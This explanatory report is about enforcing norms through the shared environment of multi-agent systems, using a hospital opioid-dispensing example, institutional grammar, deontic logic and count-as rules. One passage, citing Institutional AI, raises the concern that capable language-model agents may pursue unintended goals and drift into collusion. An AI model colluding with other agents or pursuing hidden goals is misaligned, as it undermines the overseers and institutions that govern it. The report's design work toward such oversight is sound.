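# Building institutional norms into the environment of multi-agent systems for high-stakes use

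## Agents, environments and norms

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, or agents, that act with some independence and affect one another through a shared environment. Online auctions, fleets of warehouse robots and teams of assistants that run on language models can all take this form. Such systems need rules about, say, who may bid, which robot gives way at a crossing, or who has to approve a payment. A designer can write those rules into every agent or build them into the environment, meaning the records, message channels and tools that the agents must use to do their work. Researchers have worked on the second approach for about three decades, mostly under the names "normative multi-agent systems" and "electronic institutions".

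### The basic terms

An agent is anything that acts within the system on its own decisions. It is usually a program, but it can also be a person at a screen. Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), which supplies much of the argument below, treats agents only as sources and targets of messages and assumes nothing about what goes on inside them. Many newer agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a language-model agent as such a model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets it act on other systems. The model itself only returns text, which the scaffolding can turn into a database entry or an order for a drug.

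The environment is everything outside the agents through which they perceive, act and communicate, including shared records and tools. This definition excludes all agents, whereas *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts a second language model that judges an agent's output as part of that agent's environment. The survey also defines the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. Agents change the environment's contents whenever they act, but the condition is worth keeping for the mechanism that applies the rules stored there, because a rule is of little use if agents can rewrite that mechanism.

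*Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Omicini and Odell, 2007) defines the environment as what provides the conditions in which agents exist and "mediates both the interaction among agents and the access to resources". If every message and every request for resources has to pass through the environment, a designer can check them there.

When there are several agents, the result of one agent's action also depends on what the others do. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the environment's next state given its present state sₜ and the joint action aₜ, which lists what each of the N agents does at that moment. Testing each agent alone therefore doesn't establish what the group will do.

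A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something under stated conditions. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Regulated MAS* that a constraint agents could not break would look less like a norm and more like a physical law such as the conservation of energy. This report uses the term a little more broadly, because designers can choose between blocking violations and responding to them afterwards, and it would be awkward if a rule stopped being a norm when they chose to block them.

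An institution is a set of norms, roles and procedures that determines which acts are valid and what follows from them. The economist Douglass North used the word for the rules of the game in a society, which would include quite simple conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* also requires roles with their own tasks and rules, where people in one role can hardly do their work unless those in the others do theirs. By this definition, the conventions of driving on the left, calling a country "Australia" and eating with chopsticks do not together form an institution. A Spanish fish market meets the definition, and *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, uses it as a model because sellers must deliver fish and buyers must register before trading starts, and bidding follows a fixed protocol. An electronic institution is software that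 provides such norms, roles and procedures for agents.

### A hospital example

The running example is an invented hospital ward that uses an injectable opioid, which relieves pain at the right dose and can stop a patient's breathing at ten times that dose. Three agents handle the orders. The prescribing agent, which the medical department rents from a software company, reads the patient's chart and writes an order. The pharmacist agent, which the hospital pharmacy runs on another company's model, checks the order against the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and approves or rejects it. The dispensing agent, which came with the drug cabinet, releases the dose to a nurse. All three read and write to one shared order record, and the cabinet drawer opens only on an electronic command. The hospital wants one rule to hold without exception: no dose leaves the cabinet until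 the pharmacist agent has approved the order for it.

The hospital could put this rule into the instructions of all three agents. For a language-model agent, that would mean a policy prompt, a norm that exists only as text in its instructions, with nothing else to enforce it. Or the hospital could build the rule into the record and the lock. The software that controls the drawer would then look up the order and keep the drawer shut if it found no approval from the pharmacist agent, whatever the dispensing agent had requested.

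The two designs would look the same on most days. They differ when, for example, the prescribing agent adds the note "pharmacy is fine with this one" to an order and the dispensing agent mistakes it for an approval. The patient then receives an unchecked dose under the first design, whereas under the second the drawer stays closed and a nurse has to find out why.

Here, a use is high-stakes when an error would cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, and some person or organisation would be liable for it. The opioid example meets all of these conditions. Liability belongs in the definition because software agents usually act for somebody. Noriega and colleagues compare them to an accountant who prepares a government filing for a business. The owner is still responsible for the filing, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. They also observe that trading partners sometimes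 manage without a third party to back their rules, but less often as the stakes rise. In *Characterizing Artificial Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*, Christiaanse, Ghose and colleagues similarly observe that people hold public health systems and stock markets to very high standards of accountability, and email systems to very lax ones.

### Rules inside the agents

Some of the earliest work on the problem took the first route. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a Stanford University project that aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each with its own programmer. They rejected two extreme solutions. One was a single programmer for all the robots, who would have to control everyone's machine and revise all the programs whenever a robot arrived or left. The other was to let everyone program freely and have the robots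 resolve conflicts as they arose, but then a central arbiter might be overwhelmed by appeals, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. They proposed a middle course, the social law, which is a restriction that all programmers adopt in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path".

They then proved what such laws can achieve for robots on a grid of n by n points. Under the strictest law, robots without sensors move constantly along one winding loop that passes through every point. They never collide, and each reaches any goal in on the order of n² steps, although reaching even a neighbouring point may mean touring the whole grid. A looser law, for robots that can sense others one step away, lays a coarser network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. It lets robots plan nearly optimal routes. Both results hold, in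 the paper's words, "provided that all programmers abide by the law", so a single robot driving round the loop backwards can break the guarantee.

Three years later, Tennenholtz (1998) addressed this weakness in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. He noted that if each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some of them to obey, so he looked for laws that need no policing. In the two-agent case, each agent judges a strategy by its worst possible payoff, and a law forbids some of each agent's strategies. The law is useful if each agent keeps at least one strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least t, a level the designer chooses. For the law to be stable, no forbidden strategy may guarantee an agent more than its best permitted one, as long as the other agent obeys, and all the permitted strategies must guarantee that agent the same payoff.

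Where a stable law exists, agents follow it out of self-interest, and the designer might need nothing in the environment beyond the payoffs. But Tennenholtz also showed that some encounters have no stable law. Even a stable law restrains only agents that work out their interests correctly, and the dispensing agent in the hospital misread the note although it gained nothing by doing so.

### The argument from open systems

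A second line of research started from law instead of robotics. In 1993 Jones and Sergot proposed treating legal systems, computer systems and many kinds of organisation as instances of a normative system, a set of interacting agents, human or artificial, under norms that prescribe how they ought to behave (quoted in Logrippo 2007, *Normative Systems*). What agents do can differ from what they ought to do. Logrippo argues, however, that in computing, calling a behaviour forbidden normally means that it will not take place. His example is a hospital policy that the accounting department shall not see patients' health histories. Programmers would have to translate this policy into a rule that blocks the request or penalises the employee.

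If agents may disobey, designers have to ask what can make a rule effective. This is hardest to answer for an open system, a multi-agent system whose members may come and go, have different owners, and have internal workings that cannot be inspected. The argument for building norms into the environment has one premise based on each of these three features and a fourth about the agents' conduct.

D'Inverno and colleagues define open systems as those whose components are unknown in advance and can change over time. The hospital cannot vet an agent that does not exist yet, and a visiting specialist may bring a prescribing agent that nobody on the ward has seen before.

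The members also answer to different owners. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt say in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* that members need not share any notion of global utility, meaning a common measure of what would be good overall. The company behind the prescribing agent may compete on speed while the pharmacy cares about errors, and neither can rewrite the other's code.

Members may also be mistaken or malicious, and either can lead to a patient receiving the wrong dose. Minsky and Ungureanu distinguish inadvertent violations, caused by a bug or ignorance of the rule, from deliberate ones. Their paper covers only inadvertent violations, which they call a typical concern of software engineering. They address deliberate ones in their work on security.

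Finally, Artikis and colleagues assume that the members' internal architecture is not public, so others can only infer an agent's mental state from what it does. A vendor may promise that its agent always waits for approval, but the hospital cannot confirm this by reading the program.

A rule that must hold for all members therefore cannot depend on how any one of them is built. Minsky and Ungureanu contrast open groups with close-knit ones, such as birds, which flock together because their rules of engagement are inborn, or the processes of a single program, which cooperate because one programmer or compiler gave them their rules. Members of an open group have little reason to trust one another to observe a policy unless some mechanism compels them all. Minsky and Ungureanu give the example of a shared database that some clients might overload. The policy gives each client a budget, allows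 a query only while the budget is positive, and subtracts one for each query. In a close-knit group the programmer can write this policy into every client, but in an open group something between the clients and the database has to track each client's budget.

This reasoning holds up, but it only rules out one place for the rules. Concluding that they belong in the environment takes two further assumptions. One is that the acts in question pass through the environment. Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge that they force nobody to communicate under their rules. Agents comply because the database accepts no other kind of query, so the rule's power comes from control over something the agents want. In the hospital, the locked drawer provides that control. If the ward also kept the drug on an open shelf, people could take it without following the rule in the lock.

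The other assumption is that the rule concerns things the environment can register. "No dose without an approval" meets this condition because orders, approvals and drawer openings are all recorded. "Prescribe only what the patient needs" does not meet it directly, because it concerns the quality of a judgement. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and base their specifications only on externally observable behaviour. Noriega and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a bank, whose software can prevent accounts from being overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Likewise, the cabinet can withhold a dose, but the software cannot control which patient receives it once the nurse has the syringe.

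Building norms into the environment also has drawbacks. Minsky and Ungureanu warn that a central program that checks every act becomes a bottleneck and a dangerous single point of failure, so they divide the work among many trusted controllers. Noriega and colleagues add that the rules may conflict with one another or the software may implement them wrongly. The hospital no longer has to trust three vendors about approvals, but it has to trust whoever maintains the record and the lock. That is probably a good exchange in high-stakes work, because one small, fixed piece of software is easier to examine than three changing agents.

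Norms in the environment are also easier to change, which is an advantage even when the agents are trusted. Minsky and Ungureanu want policies written explicitly rather than left implicit in the agents' code, so that people can deploy and change them. If the hospital decides that children's doses need two approvals, it edits one rule in the environment. If the rule were inside the agents, the hospital would have to ask each vendor to change it and then check that all of them had. The benefit is greater for situations that recur, and Noriega and colleagues see no need to regulate those that occur only once.

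### From programmed agents to language models

During the 2000s, researchers turned these arguments into an engineering programme. Weyns, Schumacher and colleagues (2005) argued that designers should not build into the agents those aspects of a multi-agent system that do not belong to them. The builders of electronic institutions went furthest, specifying only the roles, meetings and permitted exchanges and leaving each agent's decisions to the agent.

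The agents of that period were mostly programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast them with language-model agents, whose behaviour derives from a mass of pre-trained knowledge that they call a big black box. They worry that work on these newer agents will reinvent or ignore what multi-agent research has already worked out. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) also criticises developers for optimising single agents in isolation, although any meaningful environment already contains other agents and institutions, and recommends bringing back roles, norms and organisational structures. Meanwhile, *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) reports that systems of several language-model agents have spread into supply chains and health-care diagnostics.

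In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) return to the old design choice for these agents, proposing to move safety guarantees from the model's training to institutions that operate while the agents run, with explicit norms, monitoring and sanctions. Their reasons differ somewhat from those of Minsky and Ungureanu, who worried about strangers' programs. Pierucci and colleagues worry that a capable model may pursue goals its developer never intended, and that agents which behave well alone may drift into collusion together. They present institutions as a complement to training, which they still regard as crucial.

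A hospital that buys and configures all three of its agents does not have a fully open system, because it knows the members and they all work for one owner. In the 1990s it could have written the approval rule into each program and checked the code. It cannot do this with language models, because even an agent's owner cannot tell from inspecting the model whether it will wait for approval on every order. The hospital therefore still has some reason to enforce the rule in the environment, even though it knows every agent. The reason is weaker than in an open system, since an owner can at least test its agents at length. If a policy prompt failed only once in many millions of orders, enforcing the rule in the environment might not be worth the expense. Experiments are needed to find out how often such prompts fail.

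## Writing a norm that a machine can apply

A human pharmacist could follow the instruction "check new orders promptly", but a program could not, because the instruction does not specify which orders are new, how long "promptly" allows, or what should happen when that time runs out. The hospital could instead write, "The pharmacist agent must check an order within 30 minutes of entry, or else the order is suspended and the doctor is told." A program can do much more with this version because it sets a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Breaking the sentence into parts makes its remaining gaps easier to see.

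### The parts of a norm

Political scientists had a similar need when they compared the rules of villages, legislatures and other institutions. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom broke statements of such rules into standard elements. Ostrom's revised version (2005) has five elements: attributes, deontic, aim, conditions and "or else". In *Dissecting Policy Designs* (2011), Siddiki, Weible and colleagues added a sixth, the object, and tried out the result on four policies that shape fish farming in Colorado. The table breaks the pharmacist norm and one of Ostrom's examples, from a village with irrigation channels, into these elements.

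| Element | What it settles | Village norm | Pharmacist norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the norm binds | All villagers | The pharmacist agent |
| Deontic | Whether it obliges, permits or forbids | Must not | Must |
| Aim | The act or outcome | Let animals trample | Check |
| Object | What the act affects | The irrigation channels | The order |
| Conditions | When, where and how the norm applies | Always | On entry of the order; within 30 minutes |
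| Or else | What follows a breach | The animals' owner pays a fine | Suspension of the order; a message to the doctor |

Any element that the writer leaves out takes a default value. Ostrom reads missing attributes as "all members of the group" and missing conditions as "at all times and in all places". The pharmacist norm doesn't specify working hours, so it binds the agent at three in the morning and during a software update.

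Permission, prohibition and obligation can be defined in terms of one another. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if omitting it is not permitted. A designer still has to decide the status of acts that no norm mentions. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, consider it safer to permit a list of safe actions and forbid the rest, which seems right for an opioid cabinet, since the opposite default allows risky actions that nobody foresaw.

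The aim can be an act or an outcome, but Ostrom requires that it and its opposite both be possible. The village norm specifies an outcome and lets the villagers choose between fences and herders. Norms for software more often specify acts, even when the designer cares about an outcome. Bench-Capon, in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, explains this with two trains that share a tunnel. A crash depends on both trains, and each driver controls only one, so the norm forbids the eastbound train to enter unless the westbound one is well away, although most entries would do no harm. In the hospital, the outcome to avoid is an overdose and the act is a check, defined here as the pharmacist agent's signed entry in the order record. The software then uses the object to determine which of the ward's forty open orders that entry discharges.

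*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) divides the conditions into two kinds. An activation condition determines when the norm applies, and an execution constraint limits how the agent carries out the act. The entry of an order is an activation condition, and "within 30 minutes" is an execution constraint. If a programmer treated the 30 minutes as an activation condition, the duty would end at the deadline, so nobody could ever break it.

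Ostrom sets three tests for an "or else". A group must have decided on the consequence together, another norm must change what somebody may or must do after a breach, and somebody must have the job of watching for breaches. Frantz and Siddiki go further and write the consequence as a complete statement with its own actor. In their example, organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke the farmers' certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. By this standard, "the order is suspended and the doctor is told" is unfinished because it doesn't specify who suspends the order or who tells the doctor. The hospital decides that the order-record software will suspend the order and that the prescribing agent must tell the doctor within five minutes.

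In Ostrom's vocabulary, a statement is a rule only if it has an "or else". A statement with a deontic but no "or else" is a norm, such as the notice on a shared microwave that users must clean up their own mess. A statement with neither is a shared strategy, such as the habit that whoever placed a phone call rings back if the line drops. (Here, "norm" covers both rules and norms in Ostrom's sense.) A norm without an "or else" can still change what people do, and Ostrom represents this by adding a term δ to a person's payoff for the pride, guilt or reputation at stake. In one of her games, a household can gain five units by snatching its neighbour's goods, so the norm against snatching works only if the δ for breaking it lowers that household's payoff by more than five units. The hospital doesn't know what δ is for a vendor's program, or whether there is one, which is a good reason to write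 the "or else" out in full.

### From a sentence to rules

Prohibitions are fairly easy for software to apply. In an example from García-Camino and colleagues, a firewall can check each message as it arrives without keeping a record of it. Norms about the order of actions are not much harder. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) writes norms as qualifiers such as "must" or "before" applied to triples of role, act and object. In this notation, the hospital's rule that no dose leaves the cabinet without approval would be before((pharmacist, approves, order), (dispenser, releases, dose)). When someone requests the dose, the software only has to check for an earlier approval.

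An obligation requires more record-keeping than a prohibition because an agent breaches it by failing to act. The software must record who owes what and by when, since without a deadline it could never declare a breach.

García-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2005), in *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions*, built this machinery for a marketplace where a store manager must deliver goods within 15 days of payment. They wrote norms in the form OBLIGED (act) BEFORE (deadline) IF (condition) and translated them into rules for Jess, a program that keeps a list of facts and runs a rule whenever the facts match its conditions. When a payment appears among the facts, one rule adds the obligation to deliver and schedules a second rule for 15 days later. If the second rule finds no delivery, it adds a violation to the facts. A separate rule can then sanction the offender, for example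 by deducting 100 units of credit, and the violation can also create other obligations.

The language in *Constraint Rule-based Programming* is more general. The software keeps a "state of affairs", a set of facts that includes everyone's current obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Agents add their attempted acts to this set. At intervals, the software applies every rule whose conditions hold, adding and deleting facts until it reaches the next state, then presents that state to the agents. It treats any fact missing from the state as false, so if a pharmacist makes a check by phone and never records it, the software applies the rules as if the check had not happened.

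The authors note that an obligation with a deadline needs separate rules for acts that are on time, late or missing. With one more rule to create the obligation, the pharmacist norm becomes:

1. If the prescribing agent enters an order at time t, add an obligation on the pharmacist agent to check it, due at t + 30 minutes.
2. If the pharmacist agent checks the order before the due time, remove the obligation and record its fulfilment.
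3. If the due time has come, the obligation is still open and no violation of it is on record, then record a violation, suspend the order, and add an obligation on the prescribing agent to tell the doctor, due in five minutes.
4. If the pharmacist agent checks the order after the violation, remove the obligation and record late fulfilment.

The clause "no violation of it is on record" in rule 3 stops the software from punishing the same lapse every round. García-Camino and colleagues include a similar test in their rule, which charges €20 for a missed deadline.

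### One order, from entry to late check

Here is what the four rules do with an order that the pharmacist agent checks twelve minutes late.

| Time | Event | Obligation to check | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The prescribing agent enters the order | Active, due 10:30 | Waiting |
| 10:30 | The deadline arrives without a check | Violated | Suspended; the doctor must hear by 10:35 |
| 10:31 | The prescribing agent tells the doctor | Violated | Suspended |
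| 10:42 | The pharmacist agent approves the order | Fulfilled late | Suspended |

The late check fulfils the duty but does not erase the violation, which the hospital will want to keep on record if it counts late checks. The last entry in the table is more worrying. The order is approved but still suspended, because the norm has no rule for ending a suspension, and a patient in pain may go on waiting. An older format that García-Camino and colleagues review includes not only sanctions but also "repairs", which are actions that return the system to a proper state after a breach. The hospital needs a fifth rule that lifts the suspension when a late check approves the order.

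The trace also depends on small choices about time. Rule 2 requires a check before the due time, so a check at exactly 10:30 is late, although most people would say it was "within 30 minutes". The clock can also start at different moments. *Deontics and Time in Contracts* (Watt et al.) explains that in L4, a programming language for contracts and laws, deadlines run from the moment the duty becomes active. According to Legalese's *How obligations unfold*, when one duty follows another, the second clock starts at the event that fulfilled the first. If the hospital made the check follow a nurse's duty to record the patient's weight, and the nurse recorded it at 10:08, the check would be due at 10:38.

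Some duties should end without being either met or broken. If the doctor cancels the order at 10:12, there is nothing left to check, but the four rules would still record a violation at 10:30. NPL, a norm language published by the moise-lang software project, handles this with a "while" condition. An obligation starts as active, then becomes fulfilled if the agent does the act, unfulfilled if the deadline comes first, or inactive if the "while" condition stops holding. For the pharmacist norm, that condition would be "while the order stands".

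### Conflicts and exceptions

Suppose the hospital adds a second norm that forbids the pharmacist agent to check an opioid order until the laboratory has reported the patient's kidney function. An order comes in at 10:00, before the laboratory has reported. The first norm now requires the agent to check the order, while the second forbids it.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes the difficulty precise. In it, OA means "it ought to be that A", and OA can be true while A is false. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, argue that a specification needs some such logic as soon as it has to distinguish what ought to be from what is. In the standard version, OA means "A holds in every ideal situation". No situation can both include a check and lack one, so the hospital's two norms form a contradiction in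 this version. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including permission to release the dose.

The rule language of García-Camino and colleagues avoids that collapse by allowing an obligation and a prohibition to hold at the same time as facts, with further rules to decide between them. One such rule gives the obligation priority, and another raises an alarm for the institution to handle. If the designer writes neither, the prohibition takes priority and the software ignores the agent's attempt to meet the obligation. In the hospital, the record would then reject the check at 10:15 and, when the deadline passed at 10:30, hold the pharmacist agent in violation for not having made it.

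Lawyers settle many conflicts with priority rules, under which a specific norm beats a general one, a later norm beats an earlier one, and a higher authority beats a lower one. The kidney norm is more specific, so it should prevail. But if the hospital adopted the 30-minute norm last week and the kidney norm years ago, the 30-minute norm should prevail because it is later. Designers therefore have to rank the priority rules as well, or rank the norms pair by pair.

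Defeasible rules build such rankings into the reasoning. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule that also applies contradicts it. If the kidney norm is stronger, it suspends the duty to check while the result is missing. When the laboratory reports at 10:20, the kidney norm no longer applies and the duty returns without anyone editing it. Someone must still decide whether the check is due at 10:30 or 10:50.

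An exception is a conflict that the author of the norm foresaw. Bench-Capon recommends the form "rule, except when", because listing what to do in every state is practical only for very small systems. His example of two trains has nine joint states, but one sentence covers them all: a train must move, except that an eastbound train waiting at the tunnel must stand still unless the westbound train is away. The hospital might exempt repeat orders from the check, except when the patient's kidney function has changed since the last order.

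Nested exceptions need care in a system that treats missing facts as false. If nobody has recorded that an order is a repeat, the exemption does not apply and the pharmacist agent must check it, which is safe. But if nobody has recorded a change in kidney function, the software treats it as unchanged and waives the check for a patient whose kidneys may be failing. The safer wording exempts a repeat order only when a recent test shows that kidney function is unchanged.

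### Duties that arise from a breach

The prescribing agent's duty to tell the doctor arises only because the pharmacist agent has broken its own. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations cause trouble for simple deontic logics. Let c stand for "the pharmacist agent checks the order in time" and a for "the prescribing agent alerts the doctor". To spare doctors needless alarms, the hospital also wants no alert when the check is on time. The following four statements then describe the ward at 10:30:

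- Oc: the check ought to happen in time.
- O(c → ¬a): it ought to be that, if the check happens in time, there is no alert.
- ¬c → Oa: if the check does not happen in time, there ought to be an alert.
- ¬c: the check did not happen in time.

Each is reasonable. But in every ideal situation the check happens in time and no alert follows, so the first two imply O¬a, while the last two imply Oa. The prescribing agent therefore both ought and ought not to alert the doctor, even though everyone at the hospital would know what it should do.

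The rule languages avoid this problem because they derive duties from what has happened, not from what ideally would have happened. The hospital would write the second statement as "if the pharmacist agent checks the order in time, forbid the alert", and that rule never fires because there was no timely check. For the same purpose, L4 gives every duty two continuations, HENCE for what follows if the agent meets the duty and LEST for what follows if it does not. Such rules only run forwards, from events to duties. García-Camino and colleagues acknowledge that their engine cannot work out which acts would lead to a desired state, but they regard that as the agents' job. The limitation seems small for software that only has to apply norms.

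### Standards that resist exact conditions

None of this helps much with a norm like "The pharmacist agent must check each order with reasonable care." The grammar can classify "with reasonable care" as an execution constraint, but no event in the order record can establish whether the agent took reasonable care. The norm also fits poorly with Bench-Capon's advice that those bound by a norm should be able to tell whether they are complying.

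The hospital can replace the standard with exact conditions, for instance that the agent must open the patient's weight, kidney results and medicine list before approving. Software can verify this from the access log. But an agent could comply by opening all three and ignoring them, or break the rule just by getting the kidney result directly from the laboratory. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the vague wording and appoint a senior pharmacist to review a sample of approvals. The pharmacist records each one as "careful" or "careless", and the exact rules determine what happens next. This makes a named person responsible for applying the standard. For dangerous drugs the hospital probably needs both methods, with the exact conditions as a minimum.

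### Language models as readers and translators of norms

A language model could also act as the judge, or save people the work of encoding norms by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5VL, recognise norms and breaches. The researchers wrote six short stories for each of five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. In some stories the character obeyed the norm, with or without praise. In others the character broke it and got away with it, or received advice or a scolding. In the last kind, someone also punished the bystanders who had let the breach pass. Each model answered eight questions about each of the 30 stories and about comic strip versions of them, and the researchers marked the answers against their own.

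On text, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL typically scored above 96%. All the models did worse on images and struggled with the more complex norms. Scores on the questions about scolding and about punishing bystanders fell very low for some kinds of story. That matters for institutions, because the "or else" under which certifiers lose their accreditation has the same structure as punishing bystanders, in that both punish those who fail to punish. GPT-4o had also written the stories, which may have raised its score. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better read as a floor. Still, norms about knocking on doors are far easier to apply than reasonable care in pharmacy, and even a 4% error rate would be too high for a system managing a drug cabinet.

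Translation is in one respect a less demanding task for a model, because people can inspect the result before any patient depends on it. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Haque and Singh (2025) used ChatGPT to extract commitments, obligations and prohibitions from legal texts, and found invented content and lost nuance in the output. A model that turned "may suspend" into "must suspend" would lose nuance in this way, and the resulting rule would still run without raising an error.

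People make such errors too. In the Jess code that García-Camino and colleagues published in 2005, the norm obliges the store manager to deliver, but the deadline rule checks for a delivery by the payee and records the violation against the payee. Their next example, a delivery due between day 3 and day 15, records a violation on day 15 without checking for a delivery. Both mistakes are easy to miss when reading the code, but a test run with one on-time delivery would have exposed them. The hospital can test its own rules in the same way, with invented orders that the pharmacist agent checks on time, late or never.

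## How events in the environment acquire institutional meaning

The hospital's norms are about checks and approvals, but the software that applies them receives only data, such as a new line in the order record with a digital signature. It therefore needs a definition of which data amount to a check. The pharmacist norm provides one by treating the pharmacist agent's signed entry in the order record as a check. Such a definition is called a count-as rule because it gives an event, object or agent an official meaning. If the hospital wrote the rule badly, so that anyone's entry counted as an approval, the drawer would open for unchecked doses even if the norm about approvals was correct.

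### Institutional facts

The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who started from brute facts, which the basic sciences can explain, such as the fact that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Other facts are just as objective but depend on what people believe, as Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2022) explain in *A Conceptual Model for Situating Purposes in Artificial Institutions*. A piece of paper is money because a community accepts it as money, which physics cannot explain. Searle gave the rules behind such facts the form "X counts as Y in context C", and a fact that holds because of such a rule is an institutional fact. For example, moving a piece can count as checkmate under the rules of chess, but the same movement cannot be checkmate when two people are pushing pieces around a board at random.

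Searle called Y a "status function" because the status lets a thing do what its physical properties alone would not. *Supporting flexible regulation of crisis management by means of situated artificial institution* (De Brito, Thévin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fence that counts as the boundary of private property. People must stay out because the fence counts as a boundary, even if they could easily climb it.

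For Searle, a status depends on collective acceptance. Inside a computer system, the designer's rule replaces that acceptance. The dispensing agent does not have to agree that a signed entry is an approval, because the drawer responds to the entry either way. Outside the software, acceptance still matters, for instance if a court has to decide whether the hospital approved a dose.

### The situated artificial institution

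*Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (De Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) sets out a software version of Searle's theory, called a situated artificial institution, in which the environment affects the norms only through count-as rules. The main example is a platform for managing floods and other crises, where officials place tagged objects, or tokens, on electronic tables that detect them.

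The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains the environmental elements, which are agents, events and states. The model includes agents among these elements, although the environment as defined here excludes them. The middle layer contains the statuses, with one type for each type of element. The top layer contains the norms, which refer only to statuses.

| Type | Element | Status | How long the status lasts |
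|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person who checks in at the fire brigade's table | Firefighter | While the person takes part and any further condition holds |
| Event | The mayor puts a "launch" token on the town centre | Command to evacuate the town centre | Only for the moment of the event |
| State | The crisis in the town centre is in its preventive phase | Secure zone | While the state and any further condition hold |

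A count-as rule ⟨x, y, t, m⟩ means that element x counts as having status y once event t has happened, as long as condition m holds. For example, a person (x) counts as mayor (y) after checking in at the command post's table (t), as long as nobody else is mayor (m). A designer can leave out any part except the status. If x is left out, the status holds without belonging to any element, which de Brito and colleagues call a freestanding assignment. One status can also lead to another. A person may count as an auction participant because they count as a bidder, in which case they lose both statuses together.

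A norm in this model might read, "When a zone is secure, the mayor must command its evacuation before it stops being secure." The norm doesn't mention tables, tokens or any particular person. The model's types also rule out some meaningless norms, such as one that obliges an evacuation to perform a firefighter.

The middle layer is useful when the environment changes. Suppose the mayor starts commanding evacuations by messaging the team that carries them out, instead of using tokens. De Brito and colleagues show that the designer only has to replace the rule for what counts as a command, and the norms about commands stay the same. Similarly, if the vendor changed the format of the pharmacist agent's signatures, the hospital would edit one count-as rule and keep the norm about doses unchanged.

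Some older systems link events directly to violations. De Brito and colleagues point out that this creates extra work when several norms concern the same act. On their platform, one norm forbids firefighters from evacuating secure zones and another obliges them to evacuate insecure ones. Without a shared concept of evacuation, the designer would have to specify separately that placing a certain token breaks the first norm and that it fulfils the second, and edit both entries if the token changed.

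But duties can change even when the norms stay the same. If a zone counts as secure only up to 500 inhabitants, raising the limit to 5,000 shifts responsibility for many evacuations from the firefighters to the mayor without changing any norm. The hospital should therefore control changes to its count-as rules as strictly as changes to its norms.

The model also doesn't explain what a status is for, although its norms supply the consequences that make a status matter. Cunha and colleagues describe an agent that wants a book. It may know which action counts as a payment but still be unable to work out that paying would get it the book. They propose attaching purposes to statuses so that agents can reason about this.

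### A disputed evacuation

In the crisis example, the mayor commands two teams without professional rescue training. One team, the logistic cell, carries out evacuations, and the other, the support cell, assists it. The firefighters act separately. Four norms divide the work:

- If a zone is secure, the mayor must command its evacuation.
- If a zone is secure, the firefighters must not evacuate it.
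- If a zone is insecure, the firefighters must evacuate it.
- If a zone is insecure, the mayor must not command its evacuation.

The last norm is there because the mayor's teams have to obey any command to evacuate, whether or not the zone is secure. Without it, the mayor could send untrained people into danger.

Everyone accepts these norms, but the two sides disagree about what "secure" means. In the preventive phase, a zone counts as secure for the mayor while it has fewer than 500 inhabitants, and for the firefighters while there is no electrical danger, however many people live there. The table shows what happens in this phase if each side follows its own rule and treats any zone that doesn't meet it as insecure.

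| Inhabitants | Electrical danger | Mayor's view | Firefighters' view | Who evacuates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | Secure | Secure | The mayor's teams |
| 1,000 | No | Insecure | Secure | Nobody |
| 300 | Yes | Secure | Insecure | Both |
| 1,000 | Yes | Insecure | Insecure | The firefighters |

De Brito and colleagues focus on the zone with 1,000 inhabitants and no electrical danger. The mayor and the firefighters each think the other is responsible, so the residents stay where they are. The zone with 300 inhabitants and an electrical danger may be just as bad, because the mayor's untrained teams enter an area that may have live cables.

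Writing the two views as count-as rules lets a designer spot the disagreement before a flood. Both sides could read the four norms together and never notice it. With the two rules side by side, the designer can go through the combinations, as in the table, and find the two that go wrong.

The institution still has to choose one official definition. De Brito and colleagues merge the two rules into one. Under the merged rule, a zone in the preventive phase counts as secure while there is no electrical danger and the zone either has at most 500 inhabitants or is already secure. Two more rules make a zone insecure if it is in the preventive phase with an electrical danger, or if it is in the emergency phase.

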